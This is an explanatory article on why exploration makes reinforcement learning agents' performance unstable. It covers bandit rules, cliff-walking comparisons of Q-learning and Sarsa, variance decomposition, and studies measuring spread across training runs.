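# Exploration and unstable performance in reinforcement learning: why it limits use in high-stakes settings

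## What is exploration, and why does a learning agent need it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number designers assign to good and bad outcomes, such as +1 for winning a game. Engineers have used the method to play backgammon and Go, to control robots and to train language models.

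In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. A reinforcement learning agent finds out only how well its own action turned out, so it has to try other actions to learn whether they would have done better. Exploration means choosing actions other than the one that currently looks best, in order to learn about them, while exploitation means taking the one that looks best. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes the trade-off between the two as a challenge that other kinds of learning do not face.

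### The learning loop

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a commuter who wants the quickest drive to work but does not know how long each road takes. Each morning she looks at her situation (the time, the weather), chooses an action (a route), receives a reward (higher for a shorter drive) and updates her opinion of that route.

Her policy is the rule by which she chooses an action in each situation, such as "take the ring road unless it is raining". A policy may also give a probability for each action. One trip is an episode, a stretch of activity with a natural end. The return is the total reward she collects over an episode. If she decides at every junction, a trip contains many actions, and a slow side street may still be a good choice because it leads to an empty main road. Most agents therefore keep value estimates. The value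 of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

The simplest value estimate is an average of past results, and the agent can correct it after each new one:

new estimate = old estimate + (1/*n*) × (latest result − old estimate)

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has taken the action. If a route has averaged 30 minutes over nine trips and the tenth takes 40, the estimate rises to 31.

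A run is one complete training of an agent from a given random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end very differently, so researchers average results over many runs.

To score a whole period of learning, researchers use regret: the reward lost, up to a given time, compared with always acting optimally. For a repeated choice among *K* options, Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, write it as

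$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{A_t}\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k\,\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)]$$

In this formula, *T* is the number of choices so far, μ\* is the average reward of the best option, and μ with the subscript *A*ₜ is the average reward of the option the agent took at step *t*. The second form, which is easier to use, multiplies each option's shortfall, Δₖ, by the expected number of times the agent chooses it. If the quickest route averages 25 minutes and the commuter spends ten mornings on one that averages 32, her regret is 70 minutes. An agent that keeps making the same mistake at the same rate has linear regret, which grows in a straight line, while a good learner's regret grows more and more slowly.

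### Why taking the best-looking action is not enough

Suppose an agent has two options that either succeed or fail. The first succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.6, but the agent does not know this. It tries each once, then always takes the option with the higher observed average. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the first option succeeds and the second fails, leaving averages of 1 and 0. Later failures pull the first average down towards 0.5 but never to 0, because it includes one success. The second average stays at 0 because the agent never tries that option again. The agent therefore loses 0.1 successes per try on average, or about 100 successes over 1,000 tries.

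The true chance of getting stuck is higher than 0.2. There is also a 0.2 probability that both options fail on their first try. If the agent then picks at random until one succeeds, the first success comes from the worse option 5 times in 11, and the agent gets stuck on it for the same reason. This raises the total to about 0.29, not counting runs in which both options succeed at first and the better one then has a bad streak.

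When the gap between the options is wider, an agent that only exploits is less likely to get stuck on the worse one, but it loses more if it does. Jedor and colleagues consider success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The agent has a 0.81 chance of losing nothing after its first two tries, and at least a 0.01 chance of getting stuck on the worse option, which loses it an average of 0.8 successes per try.

The failure becomes common when there are more options. Sutton and Barto generated 2,000 random problems with ten options each and ran an agent for 1,000 steps on each problem. The agent always chose the option with the highest estimated reward, and it found the best option in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best option gave low rewards and it never went back to that option. Its average reward was about 1 per step, while the best possible was about 1.55.

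Pure exploitation works in some problems, and Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, proved which ones when the number of possible reward patterns is finite. It works if the agent knows enough about the problem to recognize a bad option once it has learned that option's true average. For example, if an agent knew in advance that the two success rates above add up to 1.1, it could work out that the second option is better after learning that the first succeeds half the time. Without that knowledge, its experience fits equally well with a world in which the second option succeeds only 30% of the time. Slivkins and colleagues call such a world a decoy. They showed that wherever a decoy exists, an agent that starts with one sample of each option has some chance, possibly a very small one, of settling permanently on the wrong option.

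Jedor and colleagues found a second exception, though it doesn't apply to an agent with only two options. When an agent has many options and little time to choose among them, pure exploitation often beats careful exploration, because some near-best option is likely to do well on its first try.

### Rules for exploring

The simplest remedy is a little randomness. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time, and with a small probability ε picks one at random from all *k* actions:

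$$\pi(a) = \begin{cases}1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/k & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest estimate}\\ \varepsilon/k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the agent chooses the best-looking action 91% of the time. *Learning to Play* (2026) excludes that action from the random pick, which lowers the figure to 90%. In the two-option example, an agent that has settled on the worse option now tries the other about once in 20 steps and can discover its error. After that, it still spends one step in 20 on the worse option. In Sutton and Barto's test, the agent with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action sooner than the one with ε = 0.01, but the agent with ε = 0.01 would eventually have overtaken it. Designers can also start with a large ε and then reduce it.

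Epsilon-greedy explores without using what the agent already knows about the other actions. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has tried two options 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third option only five times, with 2 successes. The second option is almost certainly worse than the first, but the third might be better than both. Epsilon-greedy still explores the second and third equally often, so half of those trials are wasted on the second.

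Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, makes the probabilities depend on the estimates *Q*:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}$$

The number τ is the temperature. With estimates of 0.5 and 0.6, softmax chooses the action with the higher estimate 52% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Clearly bad actions become rare. But softmax depends only on the estimates, not on the amount of evidence behind them, so it too treats the second and third options alike.

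Many modern agents adjust the probabilities of their policy directly, without computing them from value estimates. Their designers often encourage exploration with an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

For two actions, the entropy *H* is 0.69 at an even split and 0.06 at 99 to 1. The training objective becomes the return plus β × *H*, where β sets the weight of the bonus. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the bonus, the policy can collapse early onto a few actions and keep reinforcing them even if better ones exist. If β is too large, the policy stays too random to use what it has learned. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) showed that many algorithms of this type lower the entropy during ordinary training, so exploration fades whether or not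 the agent has seen enough. In language models, however, where each action is the choice of the next piece of text from a huge vocabulary, *TRE* (2026) found that the bonus can shift probability onto a long tail of invalid choices and make results worse.

A steering angle or a valve setting is a number on a continuous scale, so there is no list to pick from. There the usual method is to add random noise to the action the policy recommends:

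$$a = \mu(s) + \sigma z$$

Here μ(*s*) is the recommended setting in situation *s*, *z* is a fresh draw from the standard bell curve, and σ sets the typical size of the deviation. Most deviations are small, but they can be any size. About one action in 370 lies more than three σ from the recommended setting, so a controller that acts ten times a second takes such an action about every 37 seconds.

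The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) drops randomness and rewards ignorance. At step *t* the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where *N*(*a*) is the number of times it has tried the action and *c* sets the strength of exploration. The second term is large for actions the agent has hardly tried, shrinks each time it tries them, and creeps up while it neglects them. Take the unlucky start in the two-option example, with one success for the worse option and one failure for the better. If the worse option then alternates between failure and success and *c* is 1, the agent goes back to the better option on the sixth step.

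Thompson sampling, the oldest of these rules, dates from 1933, when William Thompson proposed it for clinical trials. For options that succeed or fail, Russo and colleagues set it out as follows:

1. For each option, keep a probability distribution over its possible success rates. With no prior knowledge, this is a beta distribution with parameters (successes + 1, failures + 1).
2. Draw one success rate at random from each distribution.
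3. Take the option with the highest draw.
4. Record the result, update that option's distribution and repeat.

An option the agent has tried only a few times has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw. After the unlucky start, the agent still has a one-in-six chance of choosing the better option next.

For the three options in Russo and colleagues' example, the rules divide the next choice like this:

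| Rule | 600 successes in 1,000 tries | 400 in 1,000 | 2 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest estimate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | about 0% | 18% |
| UCB, *c* = 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Directed exploration has a larger advantage over undirected exploration when success takes a long series of correct actions. In a task with 20 steps, two actions at each step and a reward only for getting all 20 right, an epsilon-greedy agent acts at random until the first reward arrives, because all its estimates are equal. It therefore needs about a million episodes to succeed once. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a formal version of this problem, in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially. It also shows that a UCB-style bonus avoids this exponential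 growth, and that regret for one version grows no faster than about √(*H*³*SAT*), where *H* is the length of an episode, *S* the number of situations, *A* the number of actions and *T* the total number of steps. That guarantee relies on counting visits to each situation, but an agent that works from camera images hardly ever sees the same situation twice. Sutton and Barto judged UCB usually impractical for problems with very many situations. This is partly why cruder random methods remain widespread.

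### Where the exploring happens

An agent that explores has two policies. The behaviour policy is the one it follows while learning, including exploratory actions. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest current estimate. The two can perform quite differently, so a performance figure means little unless the reader knows which policy it describes. In the ten-option test with ε = 0.1, an agent that has correctly identified the best action still takes it only 91% of the time, while its greedy policy would take it every time.

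The separation also lets an agent learn about one policy from the actions of another, provided that the acting policy at least occasionally takes every action the other would take. The actions may even come from a human expert or a conventional controller. In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past actions without taking any new ones. It does not explore, so it learns little about actions missing from the record. In online learning, the agent learns from its own actions as it takes them.

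Online learning can take place in a simulator. Sutton and Barto's test involved two million choices for each agent, and the bad ones wasted only computing time. A simulator can also start an episode in any situation, however rare or dangerous, which is seldom possible in reality. Live learning is online learning on real people, equipment or markets, where every exploratory action has a real result. Live learning ends when the operators stop updating the policy, which is then called a frozen policy.

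The consequences of a live trial depend on the setting. Russo and colleagues contrast an advertisement on a website with one on a highway billboard. The website can show a doubtful advertisement to a few visitors and drop it, whereas the billboard stays up for months in front of every driver. Slivkins and colleagues point out that the risk of an exploratory action falls on the current user, who in a clinical trial is a patient, while the benefit goes mainly to later users.

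If the three options above were treatments, one more trial of the first would change its observed success rate by less than 0.001, whether or not the treatment worked. One more trial of the third would change its rate from 0.4 to either 0.5 or 0.33. The agent would learn far more from the third treatment because only five people have had it, but for the same reason nobody can predict the outcome for the sixth.

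## Why does performance swing while an agent explores?

A random action immediately lowers an agent's reward if it is worse than the action it replaces. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the expected loss at each step is ε times the gap between the best action's value and the average value of all actions. The gap is often small because the agent can undo a poor move with its next one. In the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, Sutton and Barto describe an agent that crosses a grid while wind pushes it off course. The shortest route takes 15 steps. After 8,000 steps with ε = 0.1, the agent's greedy policy had long since settled on that route, but random moves kept its average at about 17 steps.

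The losses are much larger when one wrong action can ruin an episode. If each step carries the same independent chance *p* of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in *T* steps is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

A risk of 1 in 1,000 per step grows to 63% over 1,000 steps. To keep the total below 1%, designers would have to hold the risk per step to about 1 in 100,000. An agent can take 1,000 steps quickly. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play video games from the screen image, making about 15 choices per second of play. At that rate, 1,000 choices take just over a minute. For most of the training, they set ε to 0.1, so about 100 of those choices would be random.

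Accidents can also limit what the agent learns. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a high ε prevents long episodes when some actions are deadly. The agent then rarely sees the later parts of the task.

### The cliff-walking example

Sutton and Barto illustrate these losses with a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It loses 1 point for each step, but if it steps into the cliff it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The episode continues until the agent reaches the goal.

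The shortest path goes up one square, 11 squares to the right along the edge of the cliff, and down one square. It takes 13 steps, so its return is −13.

With ε = 0.1 and four possible actions, the agent takes any particular wrong action with probability 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. On the start square, a step to the right leads into the cliff. On each of the ten squares above the cliff, a step down does. An agent on the shortest path therefore runs the risk about 11 times, and its chance of falling on any one attempt is

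$$1-0.975^{11}\approx 0.24$$

After a fall, the agent faces the same risk again, so it averages about 0.32 falls per episode, which lower its average return by 32 points. The 13 necessary steps, the steps wasted before each fall and a few random detours bring the average return to about −50. Few episodes have a return near that average. About three in four end without a fall, mostly with a return between −13 and −20, and the rest end at −113 or worse.

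If the operators turn exploration off, the agent follows the same path and gets a return of −13 every time, even though it has learned nothing new.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent walks along the edge at all depends on how it calculates its value estimates. Sutton and Barto compared two algorithms on this task, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate *Q* for every action on every square and correct it after each step. Q-learning uses the rule

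$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

and Sarsa uses

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s* is the square the agent was on, *a* is the action it took, *r* is the reward and *s′* is the square where it ended up. The step size α sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update. In Q-learning, the term for the next square is the value of the best action there. In Sarsa, it is the value of *a′*, the action the agent takes next, which may be random.

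On the squares above the cliff, one action in 40 is a step down. For that reason alone, a Sarsa agent values each of these squares about 2.5 points lower, or 25 points over the whole edge. A detour loses far fewer points, since a path one row higher takes 15 steps and a path along the top row takes 17.

In Sutton and Barto's test, with ε = 0.1, Q-learning learned the path along the cliff edge and occasionally fell off, while Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward per episode. With exploration on, the two higher paths average about −21 or −22, because the agent is very unlikely to fall once it leaves the start square. With exploration off, they return −15 and −17, and the edge path returns more than either, so Q-learning has the better greedy policy even though Sarsa does better while exploring.

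The edge path saves only two steps over the next row up, and a fall loses about 106 points, including the repeated steps. With ten squares at risk, walking along the edge gives a better average return only if ε is below about 0.0075, or roughly one random action in 130. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that with a constant ε, Sarsa learns the values of the epsilon-greedy policy rather than the optimal one, which matters when exploration leads to large losses. If ε shrinks gradually towards zero, both algorithms end up on the shortest path.

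Cliff walking makes exploration look worse than it often is, because it has only one goal to find. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports that in simulations of a similar cliff world, with ε set to 0, 0.1 and 0.2, Q-learning earned lower rewards the more it explored. In a second grid, without a cliff, one goal was worth 20 points and another 50, and an agent that explored was more likely to find the larger reward.

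### How actions change the training data

A random action can affect performance long after the episode ends. Suppose a Sarsa agent estimates that moving right along the cliff edge is worth −10. It moves right, and its next action is a random step off the cliff, which it values at about −120. Sarsa's update rule then moves the first estimate towards −121. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate drops from −10 to about −65, and the agent starts to avoid that part of the edge. With a step size of 0.01, it drops only to about −11, and the agent probably carries on as before. A Q-learning agent in the same position leaves the estimate unchanged, because the best action on the next square is still safe.

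Once the Sarsa agent has turned away from the edge, it gathers experience of the upper rows and comes back only through random moves, so it may take a long time to correct an estimate that is too low. A reinforcement learning agent's policy decides which situations it meets next, and those situations become its training data, whereas in supervised learning the examples stay the same whatever the program has learned. Mnih and colleagues describe an agent that rates moving left as its best action and so gets most of its new data from the left-hand side of the screen. If an update makes moving right look better, most of the new data will come from the right-hand side instead. They warn that such loops can trap an agent in a poor policy or make its estimates diverge (grow without limit).

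Sarsa can diverge even in cliff walking. Sutton and Barto reproduce results from a 2009 comparison by van Seijen and colleagues, in which Sarsa with a large step size had a lower average return over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100. The policy improved at first, then got worse as the estimates diverged. A variant, Expected Sarsa, averages the values of all possible next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one, instead of using the value of a single sampled action. This keeps one unlucky draw from skewing the estimate, and the variant did better than Sarsa at every step size tested.

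Mnih and colleagues also weakened the loop by having their agent store its most recent million frames of play and train on random samples of them, so each update drew on data from many earlier policies.

*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) describes the whole process as a closed loop. Chance events in the environment affect the data used for each update, and the update and exploration noise together affect which situations the agent visits next. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) calls this loop behavioural feedback and distinguishes it from the faster control feedback, the agent's reaction to its surroundings at each instant. It adds a third kind, exo-feedback, in which the surroundings change in response to the agent, as when drivers change their routes because a learning system has changed the traffic lights.

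The loop does not explain every policy change. Schaul and colleagues found that a single update to an agent trained on Atari games typically changed its top-rated action in about 10% of situations. The rate stayed high when they trained an agent on data from a fixed policy, so new data from exploration could not have been the main cause.

### Optimism and novelty

Rules that favour unfamiliar actions, such as the upper confidence bound, concentrate the losses from exploration where the agent knows least. Optimistic starting estimates have a similar effect. If all the estimates in cliff walking start at zero, every untried action looks better than any the agent has tried, because every step loses at least 1 point. Even a purely greedy agent then has to step off the cliff at each of the 11 risky points before it can settle on the edge path. With a step size of 0.5, it falls once at each point,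 losing 1,100 points in total, and never falls again. On the same path, an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 loses that many points to falls about every 34 episodes for as long as it keeps exploring.

When a task has too many situations to count, designers can give the agent a bonus for novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) does this with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first network's output for each screen the agent sees. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent sees more like them.

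The shrinking bonus makes behaviour change over time. In one experiment, an agent played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with the bonus as its only reward. It scored best while interacting with objects such as keys, but had no incentive to continue once those interactions became repetitive, so its scores were not consistently high.

When agents received both the exploration bonus and the game's own rewards, they often turned to dangerous objects after collecting everything they could reliably get. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The paper suggests, as a guess from watching the agents, that the bonus may stay high in such situations because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agents' experience.

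The bonus helped overall, with agents reaching an average score of 8,152 in the same game, against 2,497 without any bonus. But a different bonus, based on errors in predicting what would happen next, led to a score of only 400. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could never predict which room it would end up in. It kept moving between the two rooms because the prediction error there never went away.

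### When only the exploration rate changes

Performance can also shift because someone has changed the exploration rate. For an agent that stays on the edge path in cliff walking, the approximate figures are:

| ε | Chance of a fall per attempt | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −13 |
| 0.01 | 3% | −16 |
| 0.05 | 13% | −30 |
| 0.1 | 24% | −50 |
| 0.2 | 43% | −100 |

The agent's value estimates are the same in every row. If an operator raises ε from 0.05 to 0.1, perhaps to let the agent adapt to new conditions, the average return falls by about 20 points before any learning takes place.

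Designers often reduce ε during training, so part of the improvement on a learning curve may come from the agent acting at random less often. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, but kept this effect out of their published curves by scoring the agent at a constant ε of 0.05.

*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compared several algorithms on cliff walking, with ε either fixed at 0.1 or set to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the agent has visited the square. The shrinking ε reaches 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. Every algorithm had higher returns with the shrinking ε, and in the long run the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared.

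### Two kinds of variance

A formula from probability theory, the law of total variance, separates swings that happen under an unchanged policy from those that come from changes in the policy. If *G* is the return of an episode and *P* is the policy the agent follows during it, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(G)=\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid P)\right]+\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[G\mid P]\right)$$

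The first term is the average spread of returns under a fixed policy. This spread comes from the agent's random actions and chance events in the environment. The second term is the spread between the average returns of different policies. It includes the effect of changing ε, because that changes the behaviour policy.

*The Variance of Thought* (2026) shows how to split the variance under a fixed policy further, one step at a time. Without discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, the result is

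$$\operatorname{Var}(G_t\mid s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{a_t}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{s_{t+1}}\left(r_t+V(s_{t+1})\right)\right]+\operatorname{Var}_{a_t}\left(Q(s_t,a_t)\right)+\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(G_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\right]$$

In this formula, *G*ₜ is the reward from step *t* onwards and *V* is the average return from a given situation. The first term is the variance the environment adds at this step, the second is the variance from the agent's choice of action, and the third is the variance still to come. In cliff walking, each action always leads to the same result, so the first term is zero and all the variance under a fixed policy comes from the agent's random actions. On a square above the middle of the cliff, with ε = 0.1, the choice of action adds a variance of about 380, almost all of it from the 1-in-40 chance of a step down.

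Suppose that an agent's policy changes now and then during training, so that it spends half its episodes on the edge path and half on the path along the top row. With ε = 0.1, returns on the edge path have a mean of about −50 and a variance of about 5,000. On the top path, the mean is about −22 and the variance about 300. The two terms then come to:

| Returns plotted | Variance under the same policy | Variance between policies |
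|---|---|---|
| Single episodes, ε = 0.1 | 2,650 | 200 |
| Averages of 100 episodes, ε = 0.1 | 27 | 200 |
| Single episodes, exploration off | 0 | 4 |

A learning curve plots return against the amount of training. If the policy stays the same, the curve scatters around a constant level, and averaging over more episodes makes it smoother. If the policy changes, the level moves, producing a step, a slope or a slow wave that averaging does not remove. In a plot of single episodes, the falls would almost completely hide the difference between the two paths, but a plot of 100-episode averages would clearly move between two levels.

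*Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity* (2021) reports changes of this second kind. Its agents learned in simulation to turn a robot's body by moving its legs. In a simpler, two-dimensional version of the task, the reward rose, dropped abruptly and then recovered. Training gradually made the starting positions harder, which explained a slow decline in reward but not the sudden drop. In three dimensions, the reward rose and fell for up to 60 million steps, and the agent did not find a solution until about 100 million. Each peak spanned many policy updates, so the swings were not just random noise. The policy with the lowest reward did use the feet to rotate the body, but in the wrong direction.

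Small updates can have large effects because they change where the agent goes. Mnih and colleagues found that their average scores were very noisy, which they attributed to small changes in the network that could greatly shift which situations the agent visited. The network's value estimates for a fixed set of screens rose much more smoothly over the same training. An agent's preferred actions can also keep changing without affecting its score. In the game *Pong*, Schaul and colleagues found that the action the agent rated highest still changed in about 5% of situations per update after the score had stopped changing. Many of those changes were between actions that worked equally well, so they added nothing to the variance between policies.

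The formula separates two kinds of variance but does not show what caused each. A random fall counts towards the first term in the episode where it happens. If it also makes the agent change its path, it adds to the second term in later episodes. Jabs and colleagues measured the effect of updates more directly. They updated copies of one policy with different random samples of data, then measured each copy's return with exploration noise switched off. The copies still differed in performance.

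## How large are the swings, and how much does exploration cause?

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes measures of volatility over time within one run, between runs, and between episodes of a fixed policy. For each, the paper measures both the ordinary spread and the worst results, because an agent can be consistent most of the time and still occasionally fail badly.

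### Measures of spread and risk

The measure of spread is the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, so a few extreme scores do not distort it. Chan and colleagues prefer it to the standard deviation because scores during training often cluster at two levels, near where agents start and near where they finish.

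The measure of risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. It is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction α of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[X\mid X\le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

The value at risk (VaR) is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α of returns from the rest. If α is 5% and an agent plays 100 episodes, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return of the five worst episodes.

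| Where the results vary | Spread | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, within one run | IQR of the changes between tests | CVaR of the changes, and CVaR of the drawdown |
| Between runs | IQR of the runs' scores at the same stage of training | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Between episodes of a fixed policy | IQR of the returns | CVaR of the returns |

All of these describe reward. Constraint violations during training need a separate count.

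Suppose researchers test an agent at seven regular points during training, and it scores 40, 60, 80, 50, 70, 30 and 90. Its drawdown at each test is the drop from the highest score so far:

$$D_T=\max_{t\le T}R_t-R_T$$

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 90 |
| Change | | +20 | +20 | −30 | +20 | −40 | +60 |
| Highest so far | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
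| Drawdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

The worst single drop is 40, between the fifth and sixth tests. The worst drawdown is 50, from the earlier peak score of 80 to 30 at the sixth test. The CVaR over the worst third of the changes is −35, the average of −40 and −30.

A measure of spread over time should not penalize steady improvement. If the same seven scores had risen steadily from 30 to 90, their IQR would be the same even though the agent never got worse. Chan and colleagues therefore take the IQR of the changes from each score to the next. In rising order, every change is +10, so the IQR is 0. In the original order, the quartiles of the changes are −30 and +20, so the IQR is 50.

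The drawdown also depends on how often researchers test. If they had skipped every second test, they would have seen results of 40, 80, 70 and 90, and a worst drawdown of only 10. Chan and colleagues warn that drawdowns can be compared fairly only between agents tested equally often.

The final score alone would be 90, but it would have been 30 if training had stopped one test earlier. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on standard simulated control tasks in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers usually report either the last policy or the best of those they tested at intervals, and both can be much worse than the best policy the agent had during training. Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend selecting the policy with separate validation tests, within a limit on computation.

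Even a fixed policy gives varying results. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine one robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, and another that cooks a slightly less good breakfast every day. Both have the same average return, which is 85 if a superb breakfast scores 100 and burnt eggs score 0. The interquartile range (IQR) is 0 for both robots, because the first one's 25th and 75th percentiles are both 100 and the second one's score never changes. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average score of the worst 15% of breakfasts, is 0 for the first robot and 85 for the second.

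*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) traced this kind of variation to its sources in one agent, which plays the survival game Craftax with a frozen policy. The agent continued several times from the same point in the game. When all the continuations shared the same chance events in the game, about 69% of the spread between them disappeared. The rest came from random choices in the agent's policy.

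Some apparent volatility comes from the testing itself. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separated three influences on an agent's score in a grid world: the training seed, the choice of test maps, and chance events in the test episodes. Their relative sizes depended on the measure used. One common measure, whether the agent had acquired the skill, mostly reflected chance in the test episodes.

### How much runs differ

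In an unusually large study, *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly and limits how far each update can move them. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns value estimates from stored experience and uses an entropy bonus. On 48 of the tasks, they also tested TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan.

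For each task they took the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores and divided it by the range of possible scores:

$$\text{range}=\frac{P_{95}-P_{5}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}\times 100\%$$

The 48 tasks are scored from 0 to 1,000, so a range of 29% means a run near the bottom scored 290 points less than one near the top. All the runs differed only in their random seeds.

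| Algorithm | Steps per run | Average range, whole run | Average range, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 1 million | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12% | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18% | 17% |

These averages cover 21 of the 48 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out the other 27 because on each of them at least one algorithm scored below 200 even in its 95th-percentile run, and runs that all fail have a small spread. TD-MPC, the steadiest of the four algorithms, scored that low on 17 of the 48 tasks.

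Results also differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. When a simulated two-legged walker had to stand up, PPO's scores ranged from about 200 to 900 across runs. When the agent had to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO runs failed.

Tanaka and Mahmood ran the same kind of test on supervised learning, with 100 runs each on handwritten digits, small photographs and object detection. The range was at most 5%. Those programs also started from random weights and trained on random samples of data, so these two sources of randomness do not always produce a large spread. The reinforcement learning agents also generated their own data, partly through random actions. But the tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the extra spread came from exploration.

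The scores do not isolate the effect of exploration. Tanaka and Mahmood define performance as the average return over all the episodes of a run, so it includes exploratory actions and the poor episodes at the start. A slow start cannot explain the whole spread, since PPO and SAC had a wider range in the last 100,000 steps than over the whole run.

### Why error bars hide the spread

A published learning curve usually shows the average of several runs with a shaded band around it. The band often represents the standard error, which is the standard deviation *s* divided by the square root of the number of runs *n*:

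$$\text{standard error}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The band shows how precisely the researchers know the average. It shrinks as they add runs, even though the runs differ from each other as much as before.

Suppose that 30% of runs fail and score 0, and the rest score 800. The average is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 37, so a band of one standard error either side of the average runs from 523 to 597, although every run scored either 0 or 800. With 10,000 runs, the band would narrow to between 556 and 564. The distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles would be 800 in both cases, and someone who trained a single agent would still have a 30% chance of failure.

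In this example, a band of one standard deviation would reach from 193 to 927 and still miss every failed run. Tanaka and Mahmood found the same with PPO on the pendulum task. About two-thirds of their results for PPO and SAC clearly did not follow a bell curve. They recommend drawing every run's curve faintly and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

Researchers can miss failures when they train only a few agents. If 30% of runs fail, researchers who train five agents have a 17% chance of seeing no failures.

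### Switching sources of randomness on and off

One way to find the causes of these swings is to fix every source of randomness and then let one vary at a time. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) did this in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with an agent that learned the Atari game *Breakout* by deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network. With every source fixed, five runs produced exactly the same scores. They then did five runs for each source they let vary.

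The researchers tested each agent from 100 starting positions with exploration off, so any differences came from what the agents had learned. The relative standard deviation in this table is the standard deviation divided by the average score.

| Source allowed to vary | Average final score | Relative standard deviation, final | Relative standard deviation, best test of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
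| None | 147 | 0% | 0% |
| Exploratory actions | 127 | 17% | 11% |
| Initial network weights | 109 | 44% | 24% |
| Samples of stored experience | 133 | 7% | 21% |
| Rounding in the graphics chip | 127 | 12% | 6% |
| Chance events in the game | 29 | 38% | 26% |

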